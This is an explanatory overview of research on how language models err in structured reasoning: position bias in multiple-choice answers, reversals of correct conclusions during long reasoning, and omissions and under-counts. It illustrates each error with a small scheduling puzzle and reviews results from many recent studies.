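# How language models fail on hard structured reasoning: choosing by position, abandoning correct conclusions, and under-counting

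## What are the three failures, and what do they look like?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train a very large neural network to predict existing text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such models now solve many hard problems in logic and mathematics, but some of their mistakes follow patterns. They choose an answer because of its position in a list, abandon a correct result after reaching it, or miss part of a set and report too low a count.

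Most of the recent evidence concerns reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes how they were developed. Researchers first found that prompting a model for intermediate steps improved its answers. They then trained models on worked solutions that had ended in the right answer. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right and so strengthens the habits that led to it. These rewards alone were enough to produce backtracking and self-questioning.

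A model's working is called its reasoning trace. Researchers usually measure how much a model has thought by the trace's length in tokens, which they can limit or extend by setting a thinking budget. Ku notes that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking return the whole trace, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary. With only a summary, outsiders may not be able to see an error the model made on the way to its answer.

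A structured reasoning task is a problem whose stated rules fix the answer and which takes several dependent steps to solve. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cy must each take a different shift from 1, 2 and 3, and Ana cannot take shift 1. Which rosters are possible? Three people can fill three shifts in six ways, and two of the six put Ana on shift 1, so four remain. Listing Ana's shift first, then Ben's, then Cy's, they are 2-1-3, 2-3-1, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Current models should solve this puzzle easily, but it is small enough to show each error in full.

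### Answering by position

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its position, regardless of its content. Suppose the question is how many rosters there are, and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6. A single answer cannot reveal the bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests for it by asking the question once for each rotation of the options, so that every option appears once in every position, and checking whether the content of the chosen option changes.

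| Order of the options | Letter from a model that always chooses "4" | Number from a model that always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| A 3, B 4, C 5, D 6 | B | 3 |
| A 6, B 3, C 4, D 5 | C | 6 |
| A 5, B 6, C 3, D 4 | D | 5 |
| A 4, B 5, C 6, D 3 | A | 4 |

A model that has worked out the answer chooses the same number in all four orders, so its letter changes each time. A model that always answers A chooses four different numbers, one of them correct. Ok and colleagues count this as a flip, even though the letter never changes. A model that chose "3" in all four orders would be wrong but would not flip, because its choice would not depend on position.

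A flip does not establish a bias either. A model that guesses letters at random, with equal probability, will land on the same number in all four orders on only one question in 64, so it flips on nearly every question while favouring no position. Ok and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of questions on which the answer changes from how unevenly those changing answers are spread across the letters. A claim of position bias needs evidence of both the changes and the unevenness.

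### Giving up a correct result

A reversal happens when a model reaches a correct result and then replaces it with a wrong one. On the roster puzzle, a model might list all four rosters, then reason that because Ben and Cy have no restrictions, perhaps exchanging them does not make a new roster. It then merges 2-1-3 with 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 with 3-2-1, and changes its final answer to 2. Anyone who saw only that answer would take the error for a miscount.

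 The doubt is mistaken, because exchanging Ben and Cy puts different people on different shifts.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, a counting problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, it answered 220, which is correct. With 8,000, it reconsidered the problem, wrote that it might have overcounted, and lowered its answer to 198.

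Researchers can look for reversals inside one trace or across several runs. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) locates the point in a trace where a correct solution emerges and follows what further reasoning does to it. Locating that point takes care, because a model that tries out 3, 4 and 6 in passing can mention the right number without having concluded that it is the answer. Zhou and colleagues instead compare the answers that a model gives at successive budgets. A change from right to wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. This comparison needs only the answers, but it doesn't show why an answer changed. In one of their cases, the model solved a problem and then made an arithmetic error while trying a second valid method, without having found fault with its first solution.

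Positive flips, where a model changes a wrong answer to a right one, should also be counted, because reasoning models correct mistakes by rechecking their work. The starting score matters too, because a model that starts with mostly right answers can make mostly harmful changes even if it has no bias towards error. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are right and the model changes one in ten at random, it will lose about nine right answers and correct at most about one wrong one.

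### Leaving members out and counting low

An omission is a valid member missing from a set the model was asked to give in full. If a model lists 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1, it has omitted 2-3-1. The opposite error, over-inclusion, is adding an invalid member. A model makes this error if it lists all four rosters plus 1-2-3, which puts Ana on the forbidden shift. An under-count is a reported number lower than the true one, whether or not the model listed anything.

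Recall and precision distinguish omission from over-inclusion. Recall is the share of true members that the model gave, and precision is the share of given members that are true. The list with a missing roster has a recall of 3/4 and a precision of 1, while the list with an extra roster has a recall of 1 and a precision of 4/5. Their harmonic mean, F1, is about 0.86 for the short list and 0.89 for the long one, so it doesn't show which error occurred. Strict scoring doesn't either, because it marks a set correct only if every part is correct and therefore gives both lists zero.

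A count shows even less about where a model went wrong. A model that misses 2-3-1 and wrongly admits 1-2-3 will still report four rosters, which is the correct number. Another may list all four correctly and then write "three". *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, therefore distinguishes three errors: omitting valid cases, including invalid ones, and finding the right cases but miscounting them.

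One answer that lists too few arrangements doesn't prove that a model tends to under-count. Its errors have to fall on the low side over many problems, and more often than they would if it were equally likely to misjudge valid and invalid arrangements. Suppose a model misjudges each of the six ways of filling the shifts with the same probability, one in ten. On average it will reject 0.4 valid rosters per attempt and accept 0.2 invalid ones. It omits twice as often as it over-includes because this puzzle has more valid arrangements than invalid ones. Where the rules exclude most arrangements, the same error rate would produce mainly over-inclusions, so a surplus of omissions would be much better evidence of a tendency to under-count.

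*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares models' counts of things in pictures with the true numbers. The lines fitted to the models' counts fall below the line for perfect counting, and the gap widens as the true number grows. This pattern suggests a bias toward under-counting, because random errors would fall on both sides of the line.

### Direction and accident

Long solutions can also fail by chance. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, point out that a small chance of error at each step compounds, even when the method is right. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step solution goes wrong about 63% of the time. This compounding alone gives no reason to expect low counts more often than high ones, or option A more often than option D.

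Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the distinction into a formula. They give a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to settle on one particular wrong option, and variance is inconsistent choice among the options. In the tested models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that drew longer reasoning. Much of the error on hard problems is therefore inconsistency, so a claim that models err in a particular direction needs evidence that the pattern is more than random variation.

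However, the same errors can be random by one measure and systematic by another. A model might omit 2-3-1 on one run and 3-1-2 on the next, so the missing roster varies by chance, but the list is short every time. Similarly, a model that always answers A gives the same wrong number on every run while the order of the options stays fixed. Shuffling the options between runs scatters its answers over all four numbers, even though it still chooses A every time.

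### When one error is two

The three failures can occur together. Suppose a model finds the roster 2-3-1, accepts it, and later strikes it out after wrongly concluding that Cy cannot take shift 1. Replacing the correct result with a wrong one is a reversal, and leaving a valid roster off the final list is an omission. If the model then reports three rosters, it has also under-counted. If it had never generated 2-3-1, there would be an omission but no reversal.

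Whether a measurement detects this depends on when the model discards the roster. If the model had already listed all four, its complete answer was right and then became wrong, and a comparison across budgets could show a negative flip. If it discarded 2-3-1 before finding 3-2-1, its complete answer was never right, and only someone reading the trace roster by roster would see the reversal. This is a problem for any study that assigns each error to a single category.

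A similar failure is common on questions with several right answers. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt examination questions that had one correct option out of four. The new options are statements about the old ones, such as "I or II is correct" or "III is not correct", and the model has to mark every true statement. In 58.3% of responses to the rebuilt questions, models stopped after one or two correct options although they had identified others in their traces. All of these are omissions, but they are reversals only where the model went on to reject an option it had found correct. The figure does not separate those cases from ones where the model failed to carry the option over into its answer.

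### Where the names fit

Position bias, reversal and omission are not a standard classification. Researchers also use the terms selection bias, overthinking and under-enumeration, and models make directional errors that fit none of the three. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports one such error on a test with equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements. Once proofs need more than about ten levels of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answer "unprovable", whether or not a proof exists.

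*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the broadest survey of the field, classifies failures by both the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The survey covers embodied reasoning, which depends on interaction with the physical world; informal reasoning, which includes intuitive and social judgement; and formal reasoning, which includes logic, mathematics and code. It also distinguishes three kinds of failure. Fundamental failures stem from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations are confined to particular domains. Robustness issues occur when a change that leaves the task the same alters the model's performance.

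Song and colleagues classify position bias in two places. They list sensitivity to order among the cognitive biases, a fundamental failure of informal reasoning, and they cover the reordering of multiple-choice options under formal reasoning, as a test of robustness. Under-counting belongs with counting, a fundamental failure of formal reasoning, though they do not divide counting errors by direction. Their two examples err in opposite directions. In one, a model finds three a's in a sequence that has four, and in the other, a model asked for the words containing "o" in "People enjoy music" returns all three words, one too many.

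The survey has no separate heading for reversal, in which a model abandons a correct conclusion. Its "reversal curse" is a different failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". In the closest example, a faulty word problem leads a reasoning model to produce more than 14,000 tokens of retractions and fresh attempts, but the model had no correct answer to abandon.

### Why the errors now need harder tests

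Recent models score almost perfectly on many older logic benchmarks and on exams written for people. *HyperLogic* reports that three leading models score between 98.5% and 100% on the grid puzzles of ZebraLogic. Ku reports that Kimi K2 Thinking correctly answered all 77 questions of an officially released law school admission test, and that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of the eight models in the study.

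Results like these are weak evidence about whether a bias has gone. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. A model that is nearly always right also can't show much bias, because if its answer to a question changes when the options are reordered, at least one of those answers is wrong. Ok and colleagues derive a bound under which a model that is right 99% of the time across all rotations of a five-option test can change its answer on at most 5% of the questions.

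The twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 78.5% and 83.0% on the original examination questions, and shuffling the options changed their accuracy by less than two points. On rebuilt versions of hard questions, the models scored between 5% and 38%, while thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 79.5%. The comparison with people is inexact because the volunteers answered a fixed set of thirty questions, while an adaptive procedure picked each model's questions to suit its estimated ability. But the same procedure also picked hard questions in their original form, and every model did far worse on the rebuilt ones.

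## When do models choose an answer by its position?

Researchers usually check for position bias by shuffling the answer options and seeing whether the score changes. This check found almost no bias in answers to Ku's law school questions or Liu and colleagues' original examination questions. But a model can strongly favour one position and still get the same score under every random order, so measuring the bias requires other tests.

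### How the tests work

In a shuffle test, a researcher asks a model the same questions twice, once with the options in their published order and once with them rearranged. Comparing the two answers to each question shows more than comparing the two scores, because the researcher can count how many questions the model got right only in the published order and how many it got right only in the rearranged order. These counts will be about equal if rearranging the options neither helps nor hurts overall.

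In forced placement, a more demanding test, the researcher puts the correct answer (the key) in the first slot on every question and records the score, then repeats this for each other slot. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of four-option questions correctly wherever the key is placed, and picks the first option on the rest. It gets every question right when the key is first, because its default choice is then correct, but scores only *a* when the key is in any other slot. The gap between the first slot and the others is therefore 1 − *a*.

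| Share known (*a*) | Score with key first | Score with key elsewhere | Gap | Expected score in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 62.5% |

The model has the same position preference in both rows. The gap is five times larger in the second row only because the model falls back on that preference five times as often. A small gap can therefore mean that the preference is weak or that the model rarely falls back on it. Comparing scores across random shuffles can miss the bias altogether, because each shuffle puts the correct answer first on about a quarter of the questions and so gives about the same score.

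More generally, suppose the model picks slot *j* with probability *q(j)* whenever it does not know the answer. Then:

score with key in slot *j* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q(j)*

The four values of *q* add up to 1, so the four scores add up to 1 + 3*a*, however strongly the model prefers some positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) bases a test on the case where *a* is zero. If a model ignores what the options say, its four scores must add up to 1. A sum that exceeds 1 by more than chance would explain shows that the model is responding to the options' content.

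A real model can partly know an answer and still choose by position. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" as option A, it answered A. When they rotated the options, it still answered A, although it gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in the three new orders. The option at A received the rest.

Another test compares how often a model chooses each position with how often the correct answer is there. Exam writers do not spread correct answers evenly, so a model's choices alone can mislead. Ovcharov's questions come from a bank that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission publishes for candidates to the appeal courts. The correct answer is option A on 28.9% of them and option D on 21.5%. Ovcharov showed several models the options without the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered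 A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. Its position preference alone would have produced a score of 28.7%, which accounts for most of the difference between its score and the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reported that reordering the options could change models' answers. Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models and found systematic preferences for particular option letters, which they traced to the models assigning extra probability to the letter tokens themselves. In the settings they tried, some bias remained when they told the models to avoid it and when they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

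*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) separates sensitivity to order from a preference for a position, much as Ok and colleagues do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that many studies from this period and shortly after used Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

### How large are the gaps now?

Li and colleagues ran forced placement on eight newer models, from one with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. They used MMLU, a test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and reported the difference between each model's best and worst slot. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, with or without five example questions in the prompt. All of them ran with their long "thinking" mode switched off. Six of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

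| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Each score covers so many questions that chance alone would usually produce a gap of less than a point, so most of these gaps are real. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but above that size their figures support the claim only modestly. Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-32B in three of the four settings, and DeepSeek-V4 does no better when answering directly than a model a fiftieth of its size. The way a model answers seems to matter more than its size.

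The gap can also depend on the language of the test. Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with only 1,425 questions for each slot, so a gap of a point or two could be chance. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed at 3.4 or below in every language. By the arithmetic above, weaker knowledge of a language should widen the gap, but that probably isn't the whole reason. GPT-5.2's gap in Arabic was only 6.0 points, and the model is unlikely to know so much less in Chinese than in Arabic.

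Models differ in how much they rely on position when they can't see the question. For 400 of the legal questions, Ovcharov hid the question, put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn, and asked three models to pick the option most likely to be correct. A model that ignored the options' content would have four scores adding up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct answer first and 65.0% with it last. It chose the last slot 45% of the time and the first slot less than 8%, but its scores added up to 143%, so it was also using something in the wording of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, with a gap of 8.5 points and a total of 201%. Amazon's Nova Pro had an 18-point gap and a total of 109%, which Ovcharov could not distinguish from ignoring the content.

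These gaps are much larger than users would see in practice, because users supply the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 74% on the same items when shown them in full. If it chose by position in the same way on the items it did not know, the formula above would put its gap at roughly 20 points. This is an extrapolation, because Ovcharov ran the forced placement only with the question hidden.

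The favoured position also differs between models and tasks. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, models generally scored highest when the correct answer came first. In Ovcharov's tests on legal options, twelve of the thirteen models in the main comparison chose A less often than it was correct. Ministral 8B chose A 2% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B chose it almost every time.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested for position bias in models that verify answers to questions about videos. One model watches a video and proposes several answers, then a verifier watches the same video and picks one. On 500 five-option questions from the EgoSchema benchmark, the weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, chose A more often than A was right, by 4.4 percentage points with 16 frames of the video and 8.0 points with 48. It chose E on 13.4% of the questions, although E was right on 23.4%. The stronger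 verifiers stayed within 1.4 points of the true rate for A, but verifiers at every level of ability chose the last option too seldom.

The weak verifier leaned towards A when it replied with a single letter, but not when it used the format the prompt requested. The single-letter replies showed a significant excess of A, of 6.7 to 32.4 points, in all eight comparisons where they occurred, while the formatted replies showed no significant excess in any of the ten comparisons. The verifier was not simply giving single letters on questions it was less able to answer, because on EgoSchema with 16 frames the two kinds of reply were almost equally accurate.

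An average over several models can hide one that is unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tests models that process video and sound together. Shuffling the six answer options changed accuracy on deliberately misleading questions by at most two points in five of eight open models, but it lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy by 11.2 points.

### Steady scores, changing answers

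A model's score can also stay nearly the same while many of its answers change, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked models 1,700 hard academic and legal questions with the answer options in eight different orders. When they reversed the original order, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62. It also switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions. Its score rose by six questions, although one answer in ten had changed. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers for a net gain of 26 correct answers.

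Of the questions each model answered correctly in the original order, GPT-6.1-sol answered 88.9% correctly in all eight orders, and GLM-5.3-Flash answered 52.0%. Each model's overall accuracy varied by less than three points across the eight orders.

Most of the instability in the six ordinary language models was variation from run to run rather than an effect of option order. Song, Zheng and colleagues measured this variation by also sending each question eight times in its original order. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42.1% of its initial successes when the questions were simply repeated, against 48.0% when the options were reordered. Across all six models, which also included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reordering raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over repetition. The researchers asked all six for low reasoning effort, so the figures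 may not hold for models that reason at length.

The result was different for Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option directly instead of writing an answer. Its two versions lost about 9% of their initial successes when the test was repeated with the options in the same order, and 27% to 28% when the options were reordered. Twelve models that other groups built to imitate Jev lost at most 1.3% when the order was fixed, but between 23% and 64% when it changed. The order of the options was responsible for these larger losses, so a model can answer consistently when a question is repeated and still depend heavily on option order.

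Ku's shuffle tests also show gains and losses nearly cancelling out, on a smaller scale. On 1,037 questions from ten older law school tests, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.7% in the original order and 57.5% after a shuffle. It got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only after the shuffle, so almost 30% of its results changed.

The near-equal counts alone cannot establish Ku's view that they reflect random variation and not position bias. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always answers A will also have near-equal counts, because a shuffle moves the correct answer out of slot A about as often as into it. Ku's other evidence is better. The model's choices were spread evenly over the five letters, and when Ku asked each question five times without reordering, the model gave the same answer every time on only 35%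 of them. At the model's level of accuracy, a positional habit could have affected many of its answers.

The leading models in Ku's study were right too often to show much position bias. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before the shuffle and 98.7% after, and by the arithmetic above its gap was at most about 1.5 percentage points. Position had no noticeable effect on its accuracy on this test, but that is little evidence of what the model would do on questions it could not answer.

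### One hundred options

Giving a strong model many more options can make it uncertain. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. Each list contained one of the same 30 faulty sentences and between 3 and 99 correct ones. For each faulty sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, each with newly drawn correct sentences in a new random order. An easy version drew the correct sentences from the simpler half of the pool, and a full version drew them from the whole pool.

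In the full version, every model did well with four options and worse with a hundred:

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Excess choices in first ten slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 2.5 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 points |

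The excess is the share of choices that fell in the first ten positions minus the share of correct answers there, which was about 10%. HyperCLOVA X Think therefore picked one of the first ten sentences in more than 60% of trials. It and EXAONE 4.0 almost never chose from the last twenty. The Gemini models also made many more mistakes with a hundred options, but their wrong choices were not concentrated near the start. A.X-4.0 slightly favored later sentences and was more accurate when the faulty sentence came late.

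A list of a hundred sentences makes a long prompt, and length alone might make models less accurate. Lee and Son tested this by adding irrelevant text before or after the list: Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols, or a list of meaningless items. The padding lengthened a four-option prompt from about 285 tokens to between 1,900 and 2,700, close to the 3,100 in an unpadded prompt with a hundred options. If length were the main cause, padding should have produced much of the drop in accuracy that extra options did. At a hundred options, no kind of padding lowered the accuracy of the Gemini models or A.X-4.0 by more than five points. Lee and Son conclude that the main difficulty is ranking so many similar candidates.

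HyperCLOVA X Think was an exception. In the easy version, English padding lowered its accuracy with a hundred options by at least 15 points and raised its excess in the first ten slots from 9 to 18 points. Other padding of similar length did much less harm, so the English text itself, rather than the added length, seems to have caused the harm.

The best evidence that models fall back on position when the choice becomes hard comes from comparing the easy and full versions. Both had a hundred options, but the full version had harder distractors. EXAONE 4.0's excess in the first ten slots was 1.9 points in the easy version and 31.2 in the full one. The model also made more errors in the full version, but this explains only part of the increase, because the excess among its wrong answers alone rose from about 7 points to about 36. HyperCLOVA X Think also made more errors in the full version,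 and the excess among its wrong answers rose from about 45 points to about 67.

When Lee and Son split the lists in the full version into harder and less hard ones, both models concentrated on the early options in each group, so the fallback does not seem to depend on how hard a particular list is. The study covers only one task in one language, and three of its five models showed no comparable preference. Song, Zheng and colleagues found that answers changed more often on legal questions with 32 options than on those with four, but their groups contained different questions. Lee and Son's comparison is much better controlled because they used the same faulty sentences throughout.

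### What pulls a model towards a slot?

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues attributed models' apparent preference for certain positions to the option labels. A model about to write a letter may give "A" or "C" some extra probability before the options have any influence. If so, changing the labels should change the preference. Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and then with digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first slot 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. Its rate of choosing the last slot varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. Ovcharov concludes that the preference depends primarily on position and secondarily on the label.

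That is reasonable for the avoidance of the first slot, though the experiment doesn't rule out that the model avoids whatever label comes first. The digit 1 and the first Cyrillic letter also begin familiar series. Song, Zheng and colleagues kept each label attached to its option when they changed the order, so a fixed preference for the label "C" would have led to the same option every time. Such a preference cannot by itself explain why reordering changed the answers, although their experiment was not built to separate the possible causes.

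A preference for a slot cannot be the whole explanation either. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, of which the model had effectively ruled out all but a few contenders. The researchers rearranged only the contenders in one version and only the other options in another, which left every contender with its original letter and place. Rearranging only the other options changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 14.0% for rearranging only the contenders and 17.8% for a full shuffle. For Gemma 4 12B, the corresponding figures were 6.0%, 7.2% and 11.0%. The answers still moved from one contender to another, so the options the model had effectively ruled out were affecting which contender it chose.

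A possible reason is the order in which models process the options. In most language models, attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the model processes each option using only the options before it. By the time it answers, it can draw on the whole list, but the same sentence can have a different representation as option A than as option D. Ok and colleagues account for this in their prompts by putting a reading passage before the options, so that the model can draw on the passage as it processes them.

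Backward attention would explain why ruled-out options matter. Moving one from below a contender to above it changes the text the model can attend to when it processes that contender. But neither study altered the attention, so their results only suggest this explanation. A direct test would let the options attend to one another in both directions, or not at all, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Backward attention also could explain why order matters, but not why models favor the first or last position.

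Training could determine which position a model favours. If the correct answer is A more often than any other letter in the training data, a model could learn to favour A when in doubt. A few example questions in a prompt can have a similar effect. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding five examples increased DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points when it answered directly, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 15.3 to 56.9. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of correct letters in the examples may be the cause.

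*Maya a1* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using a decision model that does not generate its answer token by token. Before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), the model was right 77.1% of the time with the correct option first and 67.0% with it last. These figures rose to 88.6% and 85.7% after fine-tuning with the options in a fixed order, and to 85.3% and 86.9% after fine-tuning with shuffled options. Higher accuracy would have narrowed the gap anyway, but the gap fell by more than two thirds while errors fell by only about half, so training evidently also changed the model's tendency to choose by position.

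When the options were shuffled during training, the model chose each slot almost equally often with three options. With twelve, its choices were as uneven as after fine-tuning in a fixed order, although there were fewer observations for each slot.

In Ovcharov's results, nearly every model avoided A, even though A was the correct answer more often than any other option. Simple imitation of answer keys therefore explains the results poorly. The models may have learned the habit from other material, or from a stage of training unrelated to exams.

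### Does longer reasoning reduce the bias?

On questions with a right answer, reasoning before answering usually reduces the gap. In Li and colleagues' English tests, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap in six of the eight models, made no difference to GPT-5.2, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap slightly. When the prompt also contained five examples, reasoning reduced the gap in every model except GPT-5.2, whose gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points. Switching on the long thinking mode reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's gap further. DeepSeek-V4 already had almost no gap to reduce. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested the mode on only these two models, both from the same developer.

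Asking a model to explain its choice before making it can instead strengthen the effect of position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave economic choices to four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and estimated how strongly position influenced their answers. Asking for an explanation first raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preference reversed and grew stronger. The researchers suggest that a written explanation may rationalise a positional choice instead of correcting it.

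*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) is less direct evidence because it covers cognitive biases in general, not the position of options specifically. It tested reasoning models from four families with thinking budgets from zero to 8,192 tokens and compared them with similar non-reasoning models. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart, and no model's bias fell reliably as its thinking budget grew.

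The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if reasoning mainly changes how often a model falls back on position. A model that works out more answers chooses by position on fewer questions, so its gap shrinks even if its preference for a position stays the same. Reasoning doesn't help in this way with economic choices that depend on taste, because they have no correct option to work out. Ovcharov's results fit this account. A step-by-step prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the legal questions from 73.8% to 80.5%. With the question hidden, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

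This account does not explain why the preference became stronger in the economic choices. This may be partly because reasoning generally made those models' choices more consistent, which would turn a slight preference into a regular one. It is also unclear how far the result extends, because all four models were small and explained themselves on request, without producing the long traces of a current reasoning model. A fairer comparison would put the correct answer in each position in turn, at several thinking budgets, and examine only the wrong answers, so that a rise in accuracy could not mask a change in the preference.

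## Why do reasoning models find the right answer and then abandon it?

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to find the right answer and to abandon it. A model that has solved a problem often keeps checking its work, and sometimes the checking leads it to a wrong answer. Models also give up correct answers when a user questions them, but in that case the user's doubt is a reason to reconsider. When a model reverses itself in its own reasoning trace, nobody else has raised a doubt.

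### How researchers detect a reversal

The most direct way to detect an abandoned answer is to interrupt the model at several points in its reasoning and check whether a correct answer later becomes wrong. At each point, researchers cut off the trace, add text that ends the thinking, and make the model answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forces an answer after every sentence. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) does so every 512 tokens, on a copy of the trace, so that the original continues undisturbed.

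Researchers compare thinking budgets in a similar way. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues make the model answer when its budget runs out. If it tries to finish early, they add the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning. Other researchers leave the trace unchanged and search it afterwards for the correct answer, usually with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output.

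All of these methods can count a reversal that didn't happen. A forced answer may be a guess, and a judge may mistake a number mentioned in passing for a conclusion. Adding "Wait" mildly prompts the model to reconsider, so a reversal that follows it is not entirely spontaneous. The count also depends on how often researchers check. In the same 240 traces, Zhou, Rong and Lin found five reversals when they checked every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they checked every 256.

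### What larger budgets did to two open models

Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, two open models with 32 billion parameters each. They raised the token budget from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. The main test was 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Budget in tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
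| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Extra thinking helped a lot at first and then stopped helping. After 12,000 tokens, accuracy on the 60 problems fell by only 0.9 percentage points, or about half a problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

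The study reports that, for DeepSeek-R1-32B on the AIME problems, answers change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right once the token budget reaches about 7,000. The ratio passes three to one at 12,000 tokens. The answer to a single problem can change several times as the budget rises.

These flip counts do not fit the rest of the study. Each is supposed to cover all flips from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. But negative flips rise from 31 when counted from 1,000 tokens to 79 when counted from 12,000. With 79 negative flips and 24 positive ones after 12,000 tokens, the model would have lost a net 55 correct answers on a test of 60 problems, yet its accuracy fell by the equivalent of less than one answer. The ratios are therefore poor evidence of how often reversals happen.

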